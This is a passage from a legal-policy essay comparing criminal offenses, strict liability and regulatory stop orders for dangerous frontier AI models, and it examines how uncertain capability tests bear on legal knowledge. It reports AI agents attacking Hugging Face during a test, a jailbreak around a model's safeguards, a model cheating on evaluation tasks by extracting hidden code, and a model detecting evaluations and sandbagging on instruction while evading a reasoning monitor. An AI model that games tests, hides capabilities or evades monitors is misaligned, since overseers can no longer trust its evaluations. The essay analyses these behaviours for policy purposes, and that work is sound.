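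This weakens one of the main arguments for a proceeding offense, that a creation offense punishes people for results they could not foresee. A creation offense that requires recklessness would mostly punish developers who saw the risk and took it. It would still leave juries to decide which risks were unjustifiable, and it would be hard to apply to a trait defined by what it "could lead to". Reason objects that the bill would outlaw models that leading developers already have. The sponsors might accept that description, since Casar has said he wants an immediate halt to certain capabilities, but the ban would then affect far more than a hypothetical future technology. (Models that developers trained before the law existed are a separate problem.)

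The ban on *possession* is also a problem because the company knowingly holds a forbidden system from the moment it reads the test result. Under the Model Penal Code, possession is a criminal act only if the person knew of her control over the thing long enough to have been able to give it up. A company that deleted the weights the same day would probably be safe in a state that follows the Code. But the sponsors want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of superintelligent systems, which implies that the company should keep the model until officials arrive. Their summary mentions no protection for a company that does so. The bill needs an exception like paragraph 6 of the illustrative clause, which lets a developer secure a model and hand it to the agency.

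If officials chose to remove the dangerous capability rather than destroy the model, they would also have to check that the removal had worked. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues tested models whose hazardous knowledge other researchers had supposedly erased. For one leading method, they recovered most of that knowledge by training the model on 10 unrelated examples. Destroying the model is more reliable, provided nobody has kept a copy. The department could also order a company to disconnect a system from the internet or make it inoperative, but such orders don't require creation to be a crime.

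Under a ban on possession, much of the punishment would still depend on what a developer did after a finding. Unlike the illustrative clause, the ban would make merely keeping the model a crime. Nobody can identify a violation of a capability-based ban until somebody discovers the capability. Before then, the ban can work only by deterring developers from risky training. The pause does more to prevent the problem because it applies before training starts, though it shares the weaknesses of any threshold based on computing power.

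### What foreign inspectors could check

A rule that depends on knowledge is especially hard to verify between countries. Sanders argues that avoiding the most dangerous forms of AI will ultimately require cooperation with China, and he told the Associated Press that the nuclear treaty Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987 was a model. Under that treaty, inspectors could count missiles and watch crews destroy them. To verify that the United States was enforcing a proceeding offense, a Chinese inspector would have to learn whether executives in California had read a particular report and what they did next, and an American inspector in China would face the same task. A government that wanted to protect its leading developer could also prevent evaluators from recording a qualifying finding.

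Chips and data centers are easier to observe. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. The data centers that house them use enormous amounts of electricity, and the largest are visible in satellite images. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, based a draft treaty on these facts in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level that would trigger the Sanders-Casar pause. Owners of all but small clusters would have to move their chips to declared facilities that inspectors could monitor.

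Treaty inspectors could count chips, but they would need other tools to establish what the chips were doing, and a country could try to hide a data center. The institute concedes that better training methods could undermine its limits, and that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty. Its draft would also forbid some kinds of research, and that research can be as hard to detect as an executive's knowledge.

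The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how a treaty can provide for inspections while national criminal law punishes individuals. Article VII requires each member state to prohibit people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do, including by passing criminal laws. Those laws must also apply to the state's citizens abroad. International inspectors visit declared chemical plants and compare what they find with official declarations. The American statute that implements the treaty punishes people who *knowingly* develop, acquire or possess a chemical weapon.

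Even the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon depends partly on intention. It exempts toxic chemicals intended for permitted purposes, such as industry or medicine, as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. Inspectors can't observe intentions, but they can check whether a pesticide plant has far more of a chemical than it needs.

An AI treaty could work in a similar way. Governments could promise each other to limit training runs and declare their chips, and each could require proof of knowledge before imprisoning its own citizens. The difficulty of verification is therefore a good reason not to make a proceeding offense the central promise of a treaty, but a weak reason against having one in domestic law.

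### Slabe's offense of failing to prevent harm

Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge, would make the crime depend on harm and on the company's precautions. He begins with the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. A person who did the same would have committed several crimes, but an AI system isn't a legal person, and companies are usually guilty only through a human being with a guilty mind. Hugging Face also didn't sue. It partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe considers rational for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry.

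Under Slabe's proposal, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set in the statute and that the company on trial developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, and prosecutors would not have to prove that the system knew or intended anything. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing, materially assisting or encouraging such harm.

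He takes this structure from section 199 of Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. The prosecution must prove that an employee, agent or other associate of a large organization committed fraud intending to benefit the organization, but doesn't have to prove that its directors knew about the fraud. The organization is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud.

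Slabe's version requires only harm, whereas the British offense in section 199 requires an underlying crime, and therefore a human fraudster with a dishonest mind. He makes this change so that prosecutors don't have to fit a machine's behavior into the definition of a human crime, but it gives companies less guidance. A bank trying to prevent fraud knows what kind of act it has to stop, while an AI developer would have to take reasonable precautions against every kind of harm above the threshold, including kinds nobody had thought of. A jury would judge those precautions after something had gone wrong.

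Slabe would make the company prove that its precautions were adequate, because it has the evidence about its own safeguards. This would probably be constitutional in the United States. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed a state to make a defendant prove a defense, as long as the prosecution had proved every element of the crime. But if a jury thought it equally likely that the precautions were adequate or inadequate, it would have to convict. That is easier to accept for Slabe's offense, which applies to companies, than for a crime that sent executives to prison.

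Slabe also considers a simpler reform proposed by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who would treat an AI system's conduct as the conduct of the company that controls it and benefits from it, much as American law treats an employee's conduct. Slabe objects that the company's guilt would then not depend on the quality of its safeguards. A court would also have to infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful behavior, which he expects to be hard to prove.

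His own offense reaches some companies that a proceeding offense would miss. A company that never tested its model, or tested it badly, would have no qualifying finding, but if the model then caused serious harm, the company would have to explain to a jury why it hadn't looked. The offense also avoids arguments about which executive read which report. The AI Agent Accountability Act also relies on reasonable safeguards, but it requires developers to have known, or had reason to know, about a hacking capability.

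Slabe's offense does not require the conscious choice that makes a proceeding offense a serious wrong. He describes it as, in substance, a negligence offense with the burden of proof reversed, so a company could be guilty even if everyone in it sincerely believed the safeguards were good. He accepts that a conviction would carry somewhat less condemnation so that the offense can reach more companies. But he rejects strict criminal liability, under which precautions would be no defense, because he thinks convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the message of a conviction and discourage useful work.

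### Strict liability in civil law

Civil liability raises fewer objections of this kind because its main purpose is to compensate for damage. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would put the development of frontier AI (the most capable models) in the same legal category as keeping wild animals, whose owners must pay for any injuries the animals cause, however careful the owners were. On Slabe's account of the proposal, the developers in the summer's incidents would likewise owe compensation for any damage their models had caused.

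The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a similar bill. Its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), limits strict liability to events, or series of events within 12 months, that cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill would cover only general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and are powerful enough to cause such harm. A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own.

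The institute's best argument is that a victim has to show what the developer did wrong to win an ordinary negligence claim, and most of the relevant documents are inside the company. Under strict liability, the victim still has to connect the harm to the model but doesn't have to find the mistake. The bill would also make a developer that publishes its weights liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. In the fictional case, the company would carry that risk from day 200, whether or not anyone had read the evaluation reports.

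But a company can pay damages only up to what it has. The institute itself argues that a single failure could be too large for any victim, deployer or insurer to absorb, and it might be too large for the developer as well. A rational company that expects to go bankrupt at $200 billion in damages has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $200 billion or $20 trillion.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes a way to deter catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. Courts could award punitive damages after smaller accidents, to charge developers for the larger catastrophes they risked. Suppose a reckless practice has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $100 trillion in damage, for an expected cost of $100 million. If the practice also has a 1 percent chance of causing a modest accident, a court would have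 to add $10 billion in punitive damages after that accident, because 1 percent of $10 billion is $100 million. The company would then face the full expected cost when deciding whether to adopt the practice.

The arithmetic is sound, but courts would need believable estimates of very small probabilities. They would also need new law, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. A $10 billion award after an accident that cost $5 million would be 2,000 times the compensation.

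### When nobody has been hurt yet

Slabe's rule and strict civil liability both apply only after harm, which is the obvious objection to them. The following variations on the fictional case assume that the Future of Life Institute's bill covers a model of this size and that Slabe's threshold is $10 million in damage, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| What happens | Proceeding offense | Slabe's offense | Future of Life Institute's bill |
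|---|---|---|---|
| The company keeps training after day 47 without approved safeguards, but nobody is hurt. | Guilty | Not guilty | Not liable |
| The company follows approved safeguards, but a customer uses the model in a cyberattack on a retailer that costs $50 million. | Not guilty | Guilty unless it proves reasonable precautions | Not liable |
| The company never tests the model, and an attacker uses it to cause $2 billion in property damage. | Not guilty | Guilty unless it proves reasonable precautions | Liable |

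Slabe and Weil can fairly answer that a developer that fears a conviction or a large judgment has a reason to improve its safeguards now. Slabe says his purpose is to change industry practice, not to increase prosecutions. Deterrence works best for harms that are fairly common and that the developer can afford to pay for. It works less well for a rare catastrophe, because executives may discount a small chance of disaster and no penalty could match the loss. A prosecutor also can't act on a near miss that falls below the threshold. The Hugging Face attack, whose damage Slabe describes as contained, might be such a near miss, even though he himself asks how many the public will tolerate.

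A legislature could enact more than one of these rules. If it enacted both Slabe's offense and a proceeding offense, a developer that continued with approved safeguards and whose model later caused harm could show the jury the agency's approval. The jury might still convict if the developer had learned in the meantime that the safeguards were failing.

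## The case for stop orders and civil penalties

Lawmakers have so far tried to control dangerous AI models mainly through published safety plans, official orders and fines. Much of this law builds on promises developers had already made.

### What the developers promised

Each leading developer publishes a safety framework that lists the capabilities the company worries about and describes what it will do when a model reaches one of them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. When a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. When a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be. OpenAI has since rated one model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical for hacking.

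The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept that argument before the company releases the model. The 2025 version extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

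Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain the firmest promise to pause training or hold back a model if the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. The news outlet Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company reasoned that the world might end up less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

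Under each of these voluntary frameworks, the company chooses the threshold, runs the test, judges the safeguards and can rewrite the document. Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge is also a decent argument for legislation, because a law can bind all of a country's developers at once, so none would lose ground to a domestic rival by obeying.

### Why a regulator might do better than a prosecutor

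Evaluations give uncertain evidence, and a regulator can act on uncertain evidence more fairly than a criminal court can. If a test turns out to be wrong, a suspension will have deprived the developer of some weeks of revenue, while a conviction may have sent an executive to prison for years. The law can therefore reasonably require much less proof for a suspension than for a conviction. If a legislature relied on prosecution alone, the government would have to either wait for near certainty before acting or imprison people over doubtful tests.

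An order can also be more specific than a criminal statute, which has to describe the forbidden conduct in advance, for models that nobody has built yet. An order can name the model, list the activities that have to stop, set a deadline and state what the developer must do to get the order lifted. If a better test becomes available a month later, the regulator can change the order.

The remaining argument is that an engineer who thinks her report could send her or her boss to prison may soften it or keep quiet. Aviation offers some evidence for this. In 2001, Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers who promptly reported a mistake would generally escape punishment, with exceptions for accidents, sabotage and substance abuse. *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (Nørbjerg, 2003) says that the air traffic service received 980 reports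 in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

The Danish controllers, however, were reporting their own mistakes, while an AI evaluator mostly reports what a model did. Under the illustrative clause, a junior evaluator commits no crime, whatever her report contains. Fear of prison would mainly affect executives and heads of safety, who might discourage their staff from putting bad news in writing. Denmark also kept its penalties for the worst conduct. Its experience is therefore a good argument for protecting people who report early, but it gives weaker support for having no criminal penalties at all.

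### The laws and bills compared

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned developers from releasing a large model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cost $500 million. Developers also could not have used such a model for much beyond training and evaluation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models regardless of how people used them. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended version contains no ban.

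Both states ended up regulating safety frameworks instead. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, that developers should adopt and publish these frameworks. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it has published, so breaking a published pledge to pause would violate the law. But the developer can drop the pledge by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

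The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but signing it helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to keep developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks (large-scale risks to the public) are acceptable. This commitment is closer than the California and New York laws to an offense for continuing after a dangerous capability is found, because it covers continued development as well as release. Signatories set their own criteria for "acceptable", but the European Commission can challenge their judgment.

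The main proposals in Congress would let the federal government intervene directly. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, and the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar power. Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, would leave the decision to a federal judge.

| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Developer's duty | Sanction | Status in early December 2026 |
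|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer, then a court if the attorney general sues | Don't release the model or use it beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance | For the gravest violations, up to 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeats | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act before amendment | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer, then a court if the attorney general sues | Don't deploy the model | Up to $10 million, $30 million for repeats | Amended version, without the ban, takes effect January 1, 2027 |
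| California SB 53 | The developer's size and its own published thresholds | The developer, then a court if the attorney general sues | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk that is not acceptable | The developer, under the Commission's supervision | Don't proceed with development, release or use | For breaches of the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Voluntary code in operation; Commission's power to fine began in August 2026 |
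| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident outside testing | Department of Homeland Security | Obey the order | Up to $20 million a day | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use | Up to $10 million per violation per day; prison for willful violations | Introduced; a sponsor is rewriting it |
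| Anthropic's AEGIS draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Obey the court's suspension | Contempt of court, under general law | Private draft |

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bad test result could never justify an order. The department could act only after an incident "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The incident would have to involve sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, loss of control, or unintended conduct that killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in economic damage. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began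 inside a test and involved an unreleased model. An emergency power shouldn't depend on a lawyer winning the argument that the agents had left the test by the time they broke in.

The FRONTIER Act would allow earlier action. The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. On a natural reading, the *risk* has to exist now or soon, but the harm could come later. A convincing test result might therefore be enough to justify action, though a court could read "imminent" more strictly and require that the harm be about to happen.

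Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator's 72-hour report could lead only to a request for a court order. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He wants courts to be able to act as quickly as they can under workplace safety law. The blogger thezvi replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that AI can cause irreversible harm, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

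Getting a court order need not take long. In a workplace emergency, a federal judge can issue a short-term restraining order without first hearing from the employer. A judge with the same power over AI models might act within hours. How much the Commerce Department would have to prove probably matters more than whether a judge or a cabinet secretary signs the order.

A fixed daily fine burdens a small company more than a large one. A company that just meets the Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold of $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a penalty of $20 million a day would ruin it. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could treat the same penalty as a business expense, at least for a few weeks. The European maximum of 3 percent of turnover would come to $1.5 billion for that larger company. The framework behind Anthropic's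 draft also ties civil penalties to worldwide revenue and raises them for repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

None of the federal proposals is close to becoming law. Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before its term ends on January 3, 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, writes that senators have discussed letting the federal government block unsafe releases, and that companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Democrats will control both chambers from January but will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his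 veto.

### The June 2026 suspension

The federal government has already stopped two models without an AI statute. In June 2026, officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's model Fable 5. The method let users make the model find software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them. The Commerce Department then placed export controls on Fable 5 and a second Anthropic model, Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

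Access stopped on June 12. The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on June 30 and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Such controls normally rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which punishes willful violations with up to 20 years in prison. If that law applied here, Anthropic was already facing an order backed by criminal penalties.

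The episode supports the case for stop orders in some ways. The government acted on evidence that emerged after release, without having to prove what Anthropic's executives had known. A proceeding offense would have been a poor tool for this problem, because Anthropic had safeguards that turned out to be weaker than it thought.

But export law was a clumsy substitute for a stop order. A restriction aimed at foreigners also cut off American users, including any who were using the models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Thezvi argues that this improvised use of export law permanently damaged relations with allies and the reputation of American technology, and that a formal mechanism would be much better. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order could restrict particular users or uses and would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The act would also prevent every other federal official,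 including the president, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official might still get around that limit by giving a different reason, such as espionage.

### Making it a crime to defy an order

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce decides whether a model is too dangerous to continue with, and the crime is disobeying the Secretary's emergency order. A developer who disagrees with the decision can contest it without risking prison. A person who willfully violates an order, or willfully directs someone else to violate it, faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

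American mine safety law already uses stop orders. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an imminent danger orders people out of the affected part of the mine. An operator who knowingly defies the order commits a crime.

This two-step design makes the criminal case much simpler. A prosecutor would have to prove that the Secretary issued the order, that the defendant knew about it and that she deliberately broke it. The jury wouldn't have to decide what a score of 7 out of 20 means or whether the chief executive understood the evaluation report. Willfulness is also easier to prove when the defendant has received an order forbidding the conduct. A developer couldn't avoid the order by retraining the model, because an order would normally cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the original's outputs.

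Suppose that in the fictional case, the outside evaluator's result reaches the Commerce Department on day 46. The Secretary decides there is no time for advance notice and serves a provisional order on day 48. The company has until day 58 to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of receiving the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order can last until day 93, so knowingly violating it by releasing the model on day 75 would be a crime. A final order issued on day 90 would last until day 180. Unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding, the company could publish the weights on day 200 without violating the act.

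The FRONTIER Act appears to bar a defendant from challenging the validity of a final order at her criminal trial, which is a constitutional weak point. The Supreme Court accepted a similar rule in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), where meat sellers who had exceeded wartime price limits could have contested those limits beforehand in a special court. The Act's rule would probably be upheld too, since the developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

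Provisional orders are more doubtful. No court could review one until a final order followed, except to hear claims that the law itself was unconstitutional. If a provisional order expired without a final order, an executive could face prison for violating an order that no judge had reviewed. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court required some meaningful review of an administrative decision before the government could use it to help establish a crime. Congress could fix the problem by letting developers quickly challenge a provisional order in court while it remained in force.

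### When the regulator is slow or doesn't know

Under the two-step design, a developer that continues without having received an order commits no crime, no matter how much its executives know. In the fictional case, the chief executive could read the report on day 47 and publish the weights that evening. An order that arrived the next morning would achieve almost nothing, because strangers would already have copies. The design could even encourage a reckless company to act quickly, before an order arrives.

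The regulator also depends on others for information. The FRONTIER Act would require ongoing assessments by a licensed outside verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Those verifiers would have to alert the government to an imminent risk within 72 hours. The bill, as introduced, appears to give the Commerce Department no general power to demand documents from anyone else. The AI Kill Switch Act would go further by letting Homeland Security issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. Thezvi adds that, under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. Cimino says Anthropic is still considering how to prevent developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator.

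The Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia shows the danger of relying on orders alone. In 2009, federal inspectors issued 48 orders withdrawing miners from parts of the mine. Investigators later found that guards had warned people underground when inspectors arrived, and that managers had recorded hazards in an internal book but left them out of the official one. In April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners. A jury convicted Don Blankenship, chief executive of the mine's owner, Massey Energy, of conspiring to willfully violate safety standards, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison. Prosecutors could bring that charge because the standards bound the company whether or not an inspector had found a violation and ordered the company to stop.

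A regulator that knows about a danger may also choose to do nothing. The Trump administration has rejected calls for more oversight of AI, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, although it acted against Anthropic's models in June. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary "may" issue an order, so a Secretary could choose to leave a favored company alone.

A waiting period like the one in merger law could deal with delay. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, usually 30 days, before completing it. An AI law could require a developer to report a qualifying finding immediately and then suspend further training, use and release for a fixed period while the agency decided whether to issue an order. The exceptions for securing and testing the model would still apply. Knowingly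 proceeding during the waiting period would be a crime, and the dates would be easy to prove. If the agency hadn't acted by the deadline, the developer could continue, so a slow regulator would delay it by a month instead of a year. Criminal liability would depend on what the developer knew during the waiting period and on the terms of an official order after that.

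## When a test result counts as knowledge, and whose knowledge it is

The laws described so far differ in how they handle five practical problems. A proceeding offense requires somebody to know about a dangerous capability, but test results are uncertain. Letting a training run continue may be an omission, which criminal law punishes less readily than an act. A statute has to define when the crime is complete. Some capabilities are discovered only after training or release. And a law that makes liability depend on knowledge may discourage people from testing.

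Slabe's harm-based offense avoids the problem of knowledge, and under a stop order the question is mostly whether the developer received the order. A proceeding offense has to specify how sure a person must be before she "knows" what a model can do.

### Aware of a high probability

Under section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, when a crime requires knowledge that a fact exists, a person has that knowledge if she is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless she actually believes that it does not. Marcus writes in *Model Penal Code section 2.02(7) and willful blindness* that the drafters were thinking of people who suspect the truth and don't find out, which lawyers call willful blindness. But the wording also covers a person who investigates as thoroughly as she can and remains unsure.

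The Code doesn't say what percentage counts as a high probability. It requires awareness, so a jury would have to consider how the chief executive interpreted a test result, not only how a statistician would have interpreted it. The exception for honest disbelief would excuse an executive who sincerely distrusted her evaluators, so the illustrative clause requires knowledge of the finding rather than of the capability itself.

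*Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022) calls the Code's provisions on mental states its most significant influence on American criminal law, but states have copied them to different degrees. Delaware uses the high-probability rule almost word for word, as Justia's *Knowledge of high probability* (2025) shows. Montana's version, which appears in a comparison from the North Dakota Legislature, leaves out the exception for honest disbelief. Wisconsin requires only that the person believed the fact existed.

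Missouri left out the high-probability rule. In *State v. Nations* (1984), reproduced by Open Casebook, a Missouri appeals court reversed the conviction of a club owner who had let a 16-year-old dance for tips. The court read the state's definition to require actual knowledge of the girl's age and treated awareness of a high probability as only recklessness.

Federal courts generally treat awareness of a high probability as knowledge only if the person also took deliberate steps to avoid confirming the fact. An executive who ordered every available test and was still only fairly sure might escape liability under a federal law that used the word "knowingly" without defining it. Congress would do better to write its own definition.

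### What one positive result proves

Suppose that 5 percent of models of a certain kind have a dangerous capability. A test detects the capability 80 percent of the time, and it gives a false alarm for 10 percent of the models that lack it. Among 1,000 such models, 50 have the capability and the test flags 40 of them. The other 950 are harmless, but the test flags 95 of those too. A developer with a positive result has one of 135 flagged models, and only 40 of the 135 are dangerous:

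(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.04 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 30%

If the developer runs a second, independent test of the same quality, it will flag 32 of the 40 dangerous models and about 9.5 of the 95 harmless ones. After two positive results, the probability that a model is dangerous is 32 ÷ 41.5, or about 77 percent. A third positive result would raise it to about 96 percent.

Thirty percent is not a high probability on any ordinary reading, but it may well be a substantial risk, which is what recklessness requires. A jury could reasonably call 77 percent high. Many people would misread the first result, because a 10 percent false-alarm rate sounds like 90 percent certainty. An executive who made that mistake would be more worried than the evidence justified, and a prosecutor would have trouble arguing that she was "aware" of a high probability that didn't exist.

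The starting figure of 5 percent matters as much as the quality of the test. It might suit a small company training a modest model. For the successor to a model that nearly crossed the threshold, 50 percent might be better, and a single positive result would then raise it to 89 percent. The same score could therefore count as knowledge at a leading developer but not at a start-up. At trial, each side would call experts to argue about the starting figure.

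Repeated tests are also seldom independent. Evaluators may use the same tasks, software or scoring rules, and a model trained on the answers could pass both tests without having the capability. If half of the first test's false alarms recur in the second, the probability that the model has the capability after two positive results is about 40 percent, not 77. In the fictional case, the company's engineers counted 6 successes on day 40 and the outside evaluator counted 7 on day 43, out of the same 20 tasks. The second result makes a scoring mistake by the company less likely, but it doesn't show that the tasks measure the capability.

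A retest can also lower the probability that a model has the dangerous capability. With the original figures, a positive result followed by an independent negative one leaves that probability at about 9 percent. The Peanut Corporation sometimes shipped food after a negative retest like this. A statute should count every result, because a developer allowed to count only the last one could keep testing until it got the result it wanted.

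### How firm real findings are

The worked example assumes that everyone agrees on the score. In June 2026, METR (2026) could not settle on one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and METR's estimate depended on how it scored those attempts.

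| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these figures robust but still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, partly because of other scores OpenAI had shared and partly because of the long-term trend in capabilities. Experts can reasonably reach a judgment this way. But if a criminal law had set its limit at 50 hours, the developer's guilt would have depended on which scoring convention was used.

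Refusals cause a similar problem in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to make biological weapons, with a threshold of 80 percent. Astra scored 63 percent but declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. Astra's real ability presumably lies between these two scores.

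Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of four such tests, though OpenAI suspected that two of the tests had become too easy to be useful. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology as a precaution and said that laboratory studies might change that conclusion. A court should not take this precaution as proof that the company believed the model had the capability, because a careful developer will add safeguards even when the probability of a capability is well below what criminal knowledge requires.

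Test results are harder to interpret when the model recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluated Astra for deception and sabotage, found that the model's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1 percent of samples at one setting and 50.6 percent at the highest setting. At the first setting, the figure for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7 percent. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were therefore weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

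A model might also hide a skill. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The experiment measured what Astra could do on instruction, and gives no evidence that it underperforms unprompted. Still, the possibility weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones, because a model can deliberately fail a task it is able to do, but can pass one beyond its ability only through cheating or luck.

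The result also depends on which version of the model is tested. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, distinguish a model without safety measures from the version that refuses dangerous requests. Tests of the first estimate what a thief or a skilled attacker could get out of the model, and tests of the second show how well the safeguards work. They reviewed the leading developers' reports in early 2025 and found that companies rarely published both sets of results. A proceeding offense should define the dangerous capability by the version without safeguards and consider the safeguards separately, under the exception for them. If refusals could prevent a finding of dangerous capability, a developer could avoid the offense with safeguards that no one had approved.

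Some test results are much stronger evidence of a capability than a benchmark score. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), experts testing the model against a well-protected browser saw it find previously unknown flaws and combine them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. That result leaves little doubt that the model can hack. Biological tests have to rely on substitutes, because no responsible evaluator would let a model help someone build a working biological weapon. A prosecutor would therefore usually find it easier to prove knowledge of a hacking capability than of a biological one.

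### The Astra chronology

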